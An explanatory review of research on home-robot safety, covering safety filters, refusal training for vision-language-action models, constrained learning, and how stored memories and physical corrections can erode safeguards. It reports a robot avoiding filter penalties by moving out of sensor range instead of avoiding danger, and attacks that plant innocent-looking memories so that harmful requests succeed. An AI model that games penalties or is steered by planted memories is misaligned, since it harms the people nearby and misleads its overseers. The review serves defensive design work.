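A safety filter doesn't necessarily make a robot worse at its job, though developers have also worried that it does, since it blocks some actions the robot would otherwise try. Oh and colleagues proved this for a perfect filter, which replaces any unsafe action the policy proposes with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy performs equally well with or without it. No policy can do better behind the filter, because the filter makes every action safe. The best result with the filter is therefore the best any safe robot could achieve, and a learning method that would normally find the best policy will still find it.

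The proof doesn't cover how the policy behaves without the filter. Both vacuum policies at the staircase could be optimal by the proof's definition, including the one that keeps driving at the stairs, so the proof doesn't contradict the Snake results. It implies that a maker should keep the same filter in training and in use, as Könighofer and colleagues also concluded.

It also assumes that the robot starts in a safe situation and that the reward and the way the world responds to the robot's actions stay the same over time. The laundry trolley violates that last assumption. An adaptive robot can replace its policy any number of times and keep the same filter, as long as its body, its load and the list of things to avoid don't change. If any of these changes, the maker has to work out the filter again.

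Perfect filters are rarely available in practice, so Oh and colleagues tried two approximations on a simulated three-wheeled vehicle. The first simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and approved the action only if the stop worked. It had no violations in any of five training runs on two tasks, and the policies did at least as well as those trained without a filter. The second used a neural network to estimate whether a situation was safe. It had some violations, but fewer than the two methods without a filter. The stopping check could be so reliable because a wheeled vehicle is safe once it has stopped, which isn't true of a humanoid.

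### A four-legged robot that plays against people

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, applied the idea to real legged robots. Two dog-sized Unitree Go2 robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on, and kept it on in matches.

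In simulation, this policy won 76.5 percent of its games and avoided violations in 90 percent. The best of four policies trained without a filter won 56 percent. When the researchers later added the same filter to those four, they became 3 to 22 percentage points safer, but their win rates barely changed.

In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training did more harm. One policy's win rate fell from 68 percent without the filter to 46 percent with it, and the policy was no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing moves that the filter rejects, while a policy trained with it learns which moves the filter allows.

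If a maker sends out a new filter as a software update to robots it has already sold, without retraining the policy, the robots may well become safer but worse at their chores. Owners would then have a motive to look for a way to switch the filter off.

Against a human opponent, the real robot avoided violations in 8 of 10 trials as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. It did better than most of the alternatives tested, and the human was deliberately trying to beat it, which visitors to a home seldom do. Still, the violations show how far a learned filter is from the perfect one in the proof. Wu and colleagues didn't test their policy without the filter, so their results don't show whether the policy itself had learned to avoid violations. The Snake results suggest that it may not have learned to do so very well.

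### When the filter stops working in a home

A home robot's safety filter can fail without anyone deciding to remove it. If an owner covers a vacuum's cliff sensors so that it will clean a black rug, any filter that relies on those sensors can no longer detect stairs. If the vacuum's policy was trained with that filter active, it may be more likely to drive toward the stairs than a policy that had experienced falls down stairs in simulation.

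The safest approach is to treat the filter and the policy as a single unit. If the filter loses its sensor or its estimate of the load, the robot should go to a safe state or switch to a slower policy that doesn't need the filter. A maker can also test every new policy in simulation with the filter off. There would probably be some simulated accidents, but a sharp rise from one version to the next would show that the policy had come to depend more on the filter.

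Counting how often the filter steps in during normal use gives a similar warning and needs no simulator. The filter steps in only when it detects a danger, so if each intervention deducts points, as in Snake, a robot can avoid the deduction without avoiding the danger, by moving where the filter's sensors don't reach. The vacuum that lost 2 points for every detected bump avoided deductions this way when it turned round.

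## Fine-tuning a robot for new household tasks

A robot can also learn a chore by copying demonstrations. When a 1X employee guides NEO through unloading a dishwasher, the recording contains the movements the robot has to make, so nobody needs to design a reward that the robot might exploit. But demonstrations normally show only what to do, so they can teach a robot to hand someone a cup without teaching it not to hand a knife to a toddler.

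### From a language model to a moving arm

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a language model trained on text. OpenVLA-OFT, the model from the stopping experiments, began as Llama 2, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, began as Google's Gemma. Developers then train the model on images paired with text so that it can answer questions about a picture. By this stage it can usually explain in words why a fork doesn't belong in a socket.

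Next comes robot training. People steer robots through many tasks, and developers record the camera images, the instruction and the movements. The model learns to reproduce those movements, a method called behaviour cloning. In a simple version, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log p(demonstrated movement | images, instruction)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the movement the person made. If p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if p is 0.9, it is 0.1. A movement is often just seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its angle and one for the gripper. The formula has no term for whether the task was a good idea.

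Some developers add a last stage that trains the model to prefer better attempts over worse ones. Similar training has made chat models much safer, but it is harder to do with robots. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), physical attempts are expensive to collect, and an unsafe one can cause damage, whereas a chat model only produces bad text.

A model can lose some of its caution when it is trained to control a robot. The models that Karne and Balaji (2026) tested in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* output only actions, so they can't refuse in words. Robot training also made it harder to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the models' internal activity.

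A robot could still refuse an instruction by not moving, but its training may not include examples of that either. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, point out that each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done, and that some developers delete the moments when the robot is still. They gave six models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, 200 times each. All six moved the robot in every run, and five completed one of the ten available tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, in 30.5 to 94 percent of their runs.

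Two of the six, both versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, also received impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese". They moved every time, and completed a different task in 61 percent of runs for one version and 73 percent for the other. When the instruction named a task they could do, they did it in at least 92 percent of runs, so the instruction affected which task they did but not whether they started.

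### Safe lessons that teach a dangerous skill

Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations to put a power bank on a tray. It learns to find the named object, grip it and carry it to the named place. "Put the power bank on the stove" requires almost the same movements, so a robot that follows instructions well may do that too, although nobody demonstrated it.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks in *HazardArena*, a benchmark of 51 hazardous scenarios. These cover seven categories, including fire, electricity, chemicals and personal injury, and are drawn partly from the principles in ISO 13482. Each hazardous task is paired with a safe one that has a matching scene and similar movements, and only the object or its destination creates the danger. If a robot can do the safe task but not the hazardous one, clumsiness is a less likely explanation.

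The researchers fine-tuned four models on 1,000 simulated demonstrations of ten safe tasks and no unsafe ones. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe twins. The table gives averages for two of the models and shows the effect of adding refusal examples.

| Model | Training examples | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe runs that reached the critical point |
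|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks and refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | Safe tasks and refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

A run reaches the critical point when the hand or the object is in a position from which harm is imminent, even if the robot then fumbles. Chen and colleagues added this measure because a low completion rate doesn't prove that a robot refused. It may have tried and failed, for example by dropping a fork a centimetre from the socket. On the task of inserting something into a power outlet, a model called NORA would look safer than VLA-Adapter judged by completions alone (34 percent of runs against 36), but it reached the critical point more often (62 percent against 46).

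They then tested π0 on a real Franka Panda arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and an operator next to an emergency stop. They used five groups of tasks, each with two safe instructions and one unsafe one, and ran 100 trials for each condition.

| Task group | Safe, after safe training | Unsafe, after safe training | Safe, with refusals added | Unsafe, with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
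| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

After training on safe tasks only, the arm completed unsafe tasks 86 percent as often as safe ones. The gap for cleaning products is larger, but Chen and colleagues warn that in long tasks like this one the arm may have started the dangerous procedure and then lost its grip. The 0.4 percent is also a completion rate, so it could leave out unsafe attempts that failed. The simulation results make this less likely, because the refusal examples also reduced the share of simulated runs that reached the critical point.

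A program made the refusal examples by planning movements in which the arm begins the task, approaches the objects and returns to its home position before the critical point. The researchers mixed these equally with the safe demonstrations. Most of the remaining failures in simulation involved pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing different things to a baby. The real arm did not have this problem with the baby tasks, perhaps because it had only one unsafe instruction per group to learn. The refusal examples appear to have covered the same kinds of hazard as the test, so the 0.4 percent is weak evidence of how the robot would handle a hazard that nobody had thought of.

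Chen and colleagues also tried using a separate vision-language model as a judge that could hold the arm still. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed all the property hazards, and it wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. They think its successes suggest that vision-language models contain safety knowledge that robot training fails to connect to movement. This is plausible, though the judge was a different, larger model than the ones controlling the arm.

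### Refusing to answer and refusing to point

The refusals that worked for the arm were movements, and research on pointing suggests that this matters. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 harmful requests about images in two forms. One asked for an answer in words, and the other asked for a point or box marking the answer on the image, which a robot could use to choose what to pick up.

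When asked for an object that would roll off a fast conveyor belt and injure someone nearby, one model refused to answer in words but drew a box when asked for one. On the 164 requests about robot safety, the five models refused an average of 43.8 percent of the questions and 12.7 percent of the requests to point. On direct requests for harm, they refused 62.9 and 19.4 percent, respectively. Instructions to refuse dangerous requests helped some models but didn't eliminate the difference between the two refusal rates.

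The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with refusals in different forms. None of the training examples came from the robot-safety set.

| Form of the safety examples | Refused to point (robot safety) | Refused to answer (robot safety) | Wrongly refused harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added examples | 4.9% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Answers in words | 3.0% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Pointing | 71.3% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
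| Both | 68.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

Training the model to refuse in words made its answers safer, but its pointing remained as unsafe as before. Training it to refuse to point improved both, but when the training data had no harmless examples in words, the model also refused more than half of the harmless questions. The model trained on both forms of refusal still protected people better than property or the robot itself, refusing to point in 97.2 percent of cases where the target was a person, 64 percent where it was property and 59 percent where it was the robot.

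These were vision-language models with no robot attached, and a box on a picture is much simpler than a movement. Still, the result gives makers good reason to doubt that sensible answers in conversation show a robot is safe.

Fine-tuning a robot on examples of refusal can also fail to teach it when to refuse. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T three times, from different random starting points, to hold still when 15 percent of the training instructions were replaced with empty, vague or random text. In 1,800 runs with such inputs, no arm completed a task, but two of the three arms often drifted by 5 cm or more. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, all three started moving every time and completed some other task in 66 to 70 percent of runs. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not ordinary instructions that can't be carried out,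 such as a request for a cup that is in the dishwasher.

### When the training examples are harmful

Chen and colleagues trained on harmless tasks. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used harmful training examples instead. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated pictures and topics. Another model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100.

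The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on unrelated pictures. It reached 41.2 on questions without a picture, so a text-only test would have missed much of the damage. Replacing 90 percent of the racist examples with harmless ones still left a score of 39.1 on the picture test. The paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, in which training changed fewer weights, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. Further training on harmless answers reduced the problem but did not remove it.

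The study used one small model, deliberately harmful data and chat answers, so it does not show that teaching a robot to fold towels will make it malicious. It is most relevant to a home robot that uses a similar model for conversation or planning, if the maker trains that model on recordings from homes and some of them contain abuse. The arm in HazardArena had a different problem. It used skills that were harmless in themselves to carry out dangerous instructions.

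### Putting a cost on unsafe movements

Refusal examples deal with tasks that a robot shouldn't do at all. A robot can also do a permitted task dangerously, for example by sweeping a glass off the counter while reaching for a plate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, address this with trial-and-error training in simulated homes. The robot earns a reward for the task and a cost of 1 for each violation, such as hitting a fragile object, touching a hot stove or knocking a knife off the edge of a table. The aim is to

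maximise the average reward, while keeping the average cost ≤ b

where b is a limit that the developer sets. In practice, the program maximises reward − λ × cost and raises λ whenever the average cost is above the limit. Suppose a shortcut past a vase earns 3 extra points and adds 2 violations. At λ = 1 the shortcut still pays, by 1 point. At λ = 2 it loses a point, so the robot learns to go round.

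Across three kinds of task, the robot's total penalty for unsafe behaviour was 83.58 percent lower than that of a robot trained only for success, and its success rate was slightly higher. On impossible tasks, its average penalty was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the other robot, so it also failed more safely. The researchers also ran the policy on a real robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object.

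However, the limit b allows some violations. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20 percent of the other robot's violation count, which is about 2.3 violations per run for finding objects. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot with 20 violations in one run out of ten and none in the rest would also satisfy it. The robot also committed more violations when the researchers trained it in simple one-room homes without the specially dangerous arrangements, averaging 5.0 per run instead of 1.9 when finding objects.

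*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the running trade-off with a learned safe region. A network estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is well above zero, training rewards only task progress. Otherwise, it rewards only getting back to safety. This resembles the reachability filters described earlier, except that the finished robot runs without the network.

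A vision-language model supplies the margins by rating each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. These ratings are then adjusted using a record of which runs were unsafe.

Tayal and Nambi report a 57 percent lower average cost than SafeVLA's across five simulated tasks. The reduction in their results table is slightly smaller, about 47 percent if each task counts equally and 55 percent if the costs are added up. It ranges from 21 percent for one navigation task to 74 percent for reaching past an obstacle with an arm. Depending on the task, 32 to 68 percent of runs reached the goal with no violation, which is better than SafeVLA in every task but still far too low for a kitchen with a toddler in it. The method also needs many near misses to learn from, and the worst household accidents are rare.

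### Success that hides a broken limit

A maker who measures only whether the robot finishes its chores won't notice most of these problems. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for violations during existing simulated tests, such as a contact force above 200 newtons, a held object tilted by more than 15 degrees or a neighbouring object moved by more than 5 mm. They didn't apply a limit if the task required the robot to break it, such as the tilt limit when putting a bottle in a wine rack.

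Fifteen models completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 percent of their runs broke a safety limit. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of each model's successful runs broke a limit. The most successful kitchen model completed 81.9 percent of its tasks and stayed within the limits in 50.1 percent of runs. Another model completed 43.1 percent and stayed within the limits in 52 percent, so the model with almost twice the success rate was no safer.

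Many of these violations would be minor at home. Pushing a salt shaker 6 mm counts as one, and the simulated kitchens contain no people. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every model broke a limit, which may mean the limit or the task needs changing. Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot arm and found that 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

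The researchers used the same checks to retrain π0.5. From 1,600 of the model's own runs, they built 607 pairs in which both runs started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. Training the model to prefer the safe run raised the share of safe runs from 85 to 90.8 percent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. A robot manufacturer could do this with recordings of ordinary chores, provided the robot's sensors can detect the violations.

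### Who demonstrates what not to do

An owner who teaches a robot to hand over a cup will naturally demonstrate only that task. Few owners would think to add examples of the robot starting to hand a knife to a toddler and then pulling back, and recording them would mean bringing a knife near a toddler. Home teaching therefore tends to produce the kind of training set that led the arm in HazardArena to complete 39.6 percent of its unsafe tasks.

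The maker is much better placed to supply the missing examples. It can generate them in simulation, as Chen and colleagues did, by keeping the taught movement and changing the object or the recipient. But many examples are needed. Five dangerous objects and four vulnerable recipients make 20 pairings, so if the owner gives 20 demonstrations and the maker matches them one for one, each pairing gets only one example. The stopping experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that each pairing also needs examples from the middle of the task, when the dangerous object is already in the gripper.

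The owner still knows things the maker doesn't, such as that the blue bottle under the sink contains drain cleaner. After a lesson, the robot could ask which objects it should never hand over and who in the house should never receive them, and the maker could turn the answers into further refusal examples. Until then, a behaviour rule outside the model, or a safety filter if it can measure the hazard, would have to prevent these unsafe handovers.

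It is also unclear whether refusals would survive a later round of safe lessons, which is what an owner would normally add, because Chen and colleagues mixed safe and refusal examples in the same training. A cautious maker would include the old refusal examples in every new round. It would also test each new skill in matched pairs before releasing it, counting both how often the robot reaches the critical point and how often it finishes. A lesson that the robot stores in memory without training would need the same tests.

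## Personal memory and learned preferences

A robot can also change its behaviour without training, by storing what people tell it and looking it up later. A maker that tests only new versions of the model won't notice the change.

*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes PHILIA, an assistant that controls Astribot's S1 robots. PHILIA keeps lasting facts and preferences in text files that people can read and edit, along with dated notes from each day's conversations. For each request, it searches the files for entries with a similar meaning and reads only those snippets. If a user once mentioned preferring sugar-free drinks, a later request for afternoon tea can bring up that note. A language model then chooses an action based on the note, the request and the robot's current view, and separate software on the robot carries it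 out.

Search of this kind usually turns every text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the request and m is a stored memory. The highest-scoring memories go to the language model. But *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a memory can closely resemble a request and still be the wrong thing to act on.

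### From tidying toys to carrying soup

Suppose a parent watches the robot put toys away and says, "I like things done quickly." The robot stores the preference but not that it was about toys. A week later the parent asks for a mug of soup "before it gets cold". Both remarks are about time, so the robot's memory search finds the note. The language model then sets the walking speed to "fast", and the robot carries the soup at 1 metre per second instead of 0.5.

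Although the note is true and nobody has altered a safeguard, the robot now needs 0.80 m to stop without spilling, up from 0.28 m. Both distances assume the reaction time and gentle braking used earlier for a full cup. If the toddler steps out 60 cm ahead, the robot could stop in time at its old speed without spilling the soup. At its new speed, it can either brake hard and spill the soup just in front of the toddler, or brake gently and hit the toddler.

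| Stage | What goes wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | The note leaves out the toys | Save the task and the speaker with the remark, or ask whether it applies to everything |
| Retrieving | The note comes up for soup | Check whether the note suits the task as well as resembling the request |
| Planning | The model picks "fast" | Apply a rule about hot liquids, or ask the parent |
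| Moving | The robot walks at 1 m/s | Enforce a speed limit for hot loads that memory can't raise |
| Afterwards | The note stays in memory | Let the parent correct or delete it |

The speed limit is the most dependable of these because it works regardless of why the model chose "fast", though the robot still has to recognise that it is carrying something hot. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) warns that one user's history can affect another's interactions. In this family, the parent's impatience could determine how fast the robot serves the grandmother. The paper recommends letting users inspect, edit and delete memories, but the parent would have little reason to delete a true statement about liking things done quickly.

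### Ordinary memories in chat and software agents

The evidence that harmless memories can weaken safeguards comes from chat assistants and software agents, and none of these studies tested a robot in a home. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (January 2026) gave five language models the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user. The memories came from the everyday conversations of ten fictional people and contained nothing malicious. Five memory systems each retrieved three memories per request, and an automatic judge counted the answers that gave harmful help.

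Without memory, the models gave harmful help for 8.6 to 23.1 percent of requests. Every memory system raised the average rate for every model. The smallest rise was from 23.1 to 26.8 percent, and the largest was from 9.0 to 30.9 percent.

Guo and colleagues explain that memories can make a harmful request look innocent. In their example, an agent that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires. When they added conversations on one theme, such as money worries, harmful answers increased mainly for requests about that theme. A home robot that remembers its owner's hobby of restoring furniture might similarly accept an instruction to mix two dangerous cleaning products.

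The soup example is closer to MemDrift, a test from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The test gives a software agent 105 work tasks in which it must choose settings, and pairs each task with five or six memories from the user's private life. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and the memories show that the user likes to skim novels. The agent should run a "comprehensive" check before merging, but the memories can lead it to choose a "quick" one. Across eight models, memories of traits such as impatience or thrift shifted 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5 to 12 percent for neutral memories.

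Dabas and colleagues refined each task over four attempts to produce the largest shift they could, so these are worst cases and don't indicate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

In June, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks on six models with several memory systems, including OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use other software. The table compares their results with those from January, both averaged over the models in each study.

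| Memory system | Harmful requests answered (January) | Tasks with badly altered settings (June) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 39% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 75% |
| A-Mem | 25% | 70% |
| MemOS | 25% | 76% |
| LD-Agent | 25% | Not tested |
| MemU | 26% | Not tested |
| OpenClaw | Not tested | 61% |

(The June paper's introduction gives 5.1 percent for agents without memory, which doesn't match its detailed results, used here.)

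Having a memory made more difference than which system supplied it. Guo and colleagues attribute Mem0's smaller rise in harmful answers to its storing abstract facts instead of detailed episodes. Abstraction didn't help with settings, where Mem0 did slightly worse than A-Mem. It may even be part of the problem, since Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often drop the personal context and store a preference as a general instruction. In the same way, the parent's remark is stored without its reference to toys.

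### Filtering what the agent remembers

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant memories is the simplest defence, but it helps only partly. It reduced the share of worsened settings for GPT-5.4 from 50 to 33 percent, compared with 7 percent for neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues also tried a separate model as a relevance filter. It removed every misleading memory in MemDrift, where private life and work are easy to tell apart. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 percent of the relevant memories and let through 10 percent of the irrelevant ones. Losing a relevant memory is dangerous if it records an allergy.

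MemGate, a small neural network from Zhang and colleagues, compares each memory with the request and turns down the parts of the memory that shouldn't count. Suppose three numbers stand for speed, food and toys. The soup request is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the remark about quickness is (0.8, 0, 0.6), which gives a similarity of 0.48. If MemGate cuts the remark's speed number to a tenth, the similarity falls to 0.08, and other memories will probably rank above it. (The real lists have 384 numbers, and none has such a neat meaning.)

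In OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, MemGate reduced the share of answers affected by unrelated personal memories from 27 to 3.5 percent. It also reduced altered settings, and the agent's score on a test of useful memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

Guo and colleagues had the agent identify memories that might excuse a harmful request, then reminded it not to use them that way. Harmful answers fell by about 27 percent on average. With GPT-4o-mini and two of the three memory systems tested, the agent gave harmful answers less often than the same model without memory. With the third, A-Mem, the agent also became noticeably worse at using memories for ordinary questions.

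People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. When Zhang and colleagues planted innocent-looking memories before making a harmful request, the request succeeded 19 to 23 percent of the time on average, depending on the system, compared with 3 percent without memory. The attacker needed only ordinary conversation, which a home robot may allow any visitor to have.

### When memory makes a robot safer

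Removing personal memory would also remove useful protection. A robot that knows a resident is frail can keep more distance, walk more slowly and put a hot drink on the table instead of in a shaking hand. Without that knowledge, it has to treat everyone as frail or take the same risks with everyone. *M2HRI* (2026) found that long-term memory significantly improved robot agents' awareness of users' preferences, while agents without it held coherent but impersonal conversations.

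Memory can also reveal hazards outside the camera's view. SafeMem, the object memory that recorded a power strip near a plant, includes a risk check that uses the updated memory before the robot acts. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* compares this check with one that uses only the current image.

*PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can combine a visible danger with stored information about the person in danger. The researchers edited people, pets and hazards into photographs of rooms and wrote fictional memories for them. For example, the image might show that someone has fallen, while the memory records a health condition that affects how to help. The memory store also contained different facts about similar-looking people, and the request didn't name anyone.

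The main test had 1,024 requests. In 140 cases, a good answer had to deal adequately with the hazard, avoid seriously harmful advice and use the right person's information. The first column of results is for runs where consulting memory was optional for the model, and the second is for runs where it received the retrieved memories automatically.

| Model | Full success, model decides | Full success, memories supplied |
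|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after PReMind training | 28.6% | 35.3% |

GPT-6.1 Sol adequately handled 98.4 percent of the urgent hazards in the main test, so its low first score mostly reflects missing personal information. A maker could get much of the improvement by always supplying memories in an emergency. But supplying them for every request would bring irrelevant memories into ordinary tasks, as with the soup.

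PReMind training rewarded the small model for consulting memory when needed, using the right facts and responding to the hazard. The emergencies used in training all showed collapsed or distressed people. The model scored 46 percent on new cases of that kind, but only 14.3 percent on other hazards, such as dangerous machinery and animals. It also raised more false alarms on safe requests than before.

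Volunteers judged that the personal facts changed the appropriate action in 52 of the 56 cases they reviewed, which supports giving robots this kind of memory. But no doctor validated the recommended actions, and the models only gave advice about edited images. A robot would also have to reach the person and help without causing another injury.

### When an illness ends and comes back

A protective memory is useful only if the robot still has it when the need returns. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates households in which a resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again. Objects move during the illness, so a drinking glass, for example, is more likely to be by the bed than in the kitchen. Nobody tells the robot about the illness, and it has to find objects by checking up to three rooms.

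Some versions of the robot had a language model write summaries each night, while others kept the raw record of where they had seen each object. A language model that read the raw record chose the right room at the first attempt 85.2 percent of the time, and adding summaries changed that by less than the margin of error. A simple rule that used no language model and searched the most recently recorded rooms first scored 82.1 percent. The two methods that relied only on summaries scored 76 and 77 percent.

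In a longer test with three households, the simple rule's accuracy fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness and by 31 on the first day of the second. The accuracy of one of the summary methods fell by 51 points and then 48, so it had retained little from the first illness.

The summaries had recorded where objects were put but not why. In the main test, a week after the recovery, 426 notes still listed objects in the rooms where they had been kept during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone had been ill. When the researchers told one system the reason, a later nightly update deleted that information in seven of eight runs.

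This study tested object finding, but the same loss could affect safety. Suppose a robot learns to walk slowly past a grandfather because he is recovering from a hip operation. If its summary keeps only "walk slowly in the hallway", the robot may hurry past him in the kitchen and keep walking slowly in the hallway after he has recovered. Keeping the original conversation would let it look up the reason. The simulated records took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so storage is no obstacle, although a detailed record of someone's illness raises privacy concerns.

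### What a push means

People also express preferences by pushing a robot's arm. Traditionally, a robot treated a push as a disturbance and then returned to its original path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed treating the push as information about how the person wants the task done.

Their robot scores each possible path by features, such as its height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. After a push, it estimates the path the person would prefer and updates every weight. If higher weights mean that the robot wants more of a feature, the rule is:

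new weight = old weight + α × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

The constant α sets how much the robot learns from each push. Suppose an arm carrying a mug would pass 40 cm from a woman and 30 cm above the table. She pushes it to 55 cm away, but her push also lowers it to 20 cm above the table. With α = 1, distances in metres and both weights starting at zero, the weight for distance from her becomes 0.15 and the weight for height becomes −0.10. The robot has learned to keep away from her, as she wanted, but also to carry mugs low, which she didn't intend.

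The result is worse if the robot has no feature for distance from people, because then it learns only to carry mugs low. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot to make it stay farther away from them, but the robot learns to move closer to the table. The paper proposes that a robot should learn less from a push that its known features explain poorly.

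Later methods reduce the guesswork in other ways. A 2018 follow-up by Bajcsy and colleagues, cited in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), has the robot learn about one feature at a time. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has it interpret several pushes together, since a person may use one push to fix a side effect of another. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines pushes with demonstrations and choices between movements. *QuickLAP* (2025) adds spoken explanations, so the woman could say "not so close to me" as she pushes.

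*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reverses the procedure. The robot replays a fixed movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving only the laptop solves the problem, that is much better evidence that the laptop was the cause. The method avoids accidental changes to the arm's height or posture, but works only for things people can move.

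Even a push that the robot interprets correctly can weaken a safeguard if safety is one of the weights. Suppose the weight for keeping away from people starts at 1 and falls by 0.15 each time a resident pulls the arm closer to take a cup. After seven pulls it is −0.05, and the robot slightly prefers paths close to people. The pulls would not reduce a minimum distance that the robot enforces separately from its preferences.

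### Letting memory choose the task but not the limits

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each user's preferences and where things are, and uses both to choose tasks for a vision-language-action model whose weights don't change. A separate shield checks the model's movements and doesn't use the stored preferences.

For each short sequence of movements, the shield predicts where the gripper and any held object will go. If a movement would bring either too close to an obstacle, the shield blocks that movement and all later ones in the sequence. For example, if the sixth of eight movements is unsafe, the arm makes the first five and the shield checks again. If the first is unsafe, the arm backs away.

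When a real laboratory arm made sandwiches, all 24 steps matched preferences that users had given in earlier conversations. After users changed their preferences, 20 of 24 steps were correct. In another demonstration, the robot's memory listed a carrot under a lid. When the robot found meat there instead, it updated its memory and refused to serve the meat to a vegetarian. When the researchers put an obstacle in the arm's way, the arm completed all 20 runs without contact with the shield on, and none of 20 with it off.

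In 900 simulated runs with a model already fine-tuned for safety, the shield reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52.6 to 6.1 percent. The share that finished the task without a violation barely changed, from 25.3 to 25.6 percent. Over two thirds of the shielded runs avoided a violation but did not finish the task.

CarryOn's shield wouldn't solve the soup problem, because it checks distances and doesn't account for heat or spilling. PHILIA prevents stored text from controlling the motors directly, but a preference can still affect the motion if the robot accepts "fast" as part of a request. PHILIA's main experiment tested whether 483 typed or spoken-style requests reached the right function, so it provides no evidence about this risk.

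A speed limit could handle the soup by taking the lowest of three values:

speed = min(preferred speed, limit for the load, limit for the person nearby)

A parent might prefer that the robot walk at 1 metre per second, but if the limit for carrying hot soup is 0.5, it walks at 0.5. If it remembers that the grandmother is frail, it could slow to 0.3 near her. Memory can then make the robot slower than the soup limit but never faster, and a mistaken note about frailty would only slow the robot down. Allowing memory only to tighten a limit doesn't suit every case, since a robot that helps a frail person stand up may have to come closer to be safe.

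Some decisions don't reduce to a number, such as whether to hand the grandmother a kettle. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, describe a guard for software agents that chooses between acting, asking and refusing. If refusing is the most likely choice, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

share = p(act) / (p(act) + p(ask))

and acts only if the share reaches a threshold. With probabilities of 0.5 for acting, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, the share is 0.625, so the agent acts at a threshold of 0.6 and asks at 0.7. Raising the threshold around a frail resident would make a robot ask more often, and lowering it could never cancel a refusal.

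However, the guard reads the user's memory before it produces those probabilities, so a misleading note could still make a refusal less likely. Its developers trained it on such notes to make it resistant to them. A speed limit in the motor controller needs no such training because the controller never reads the notes.

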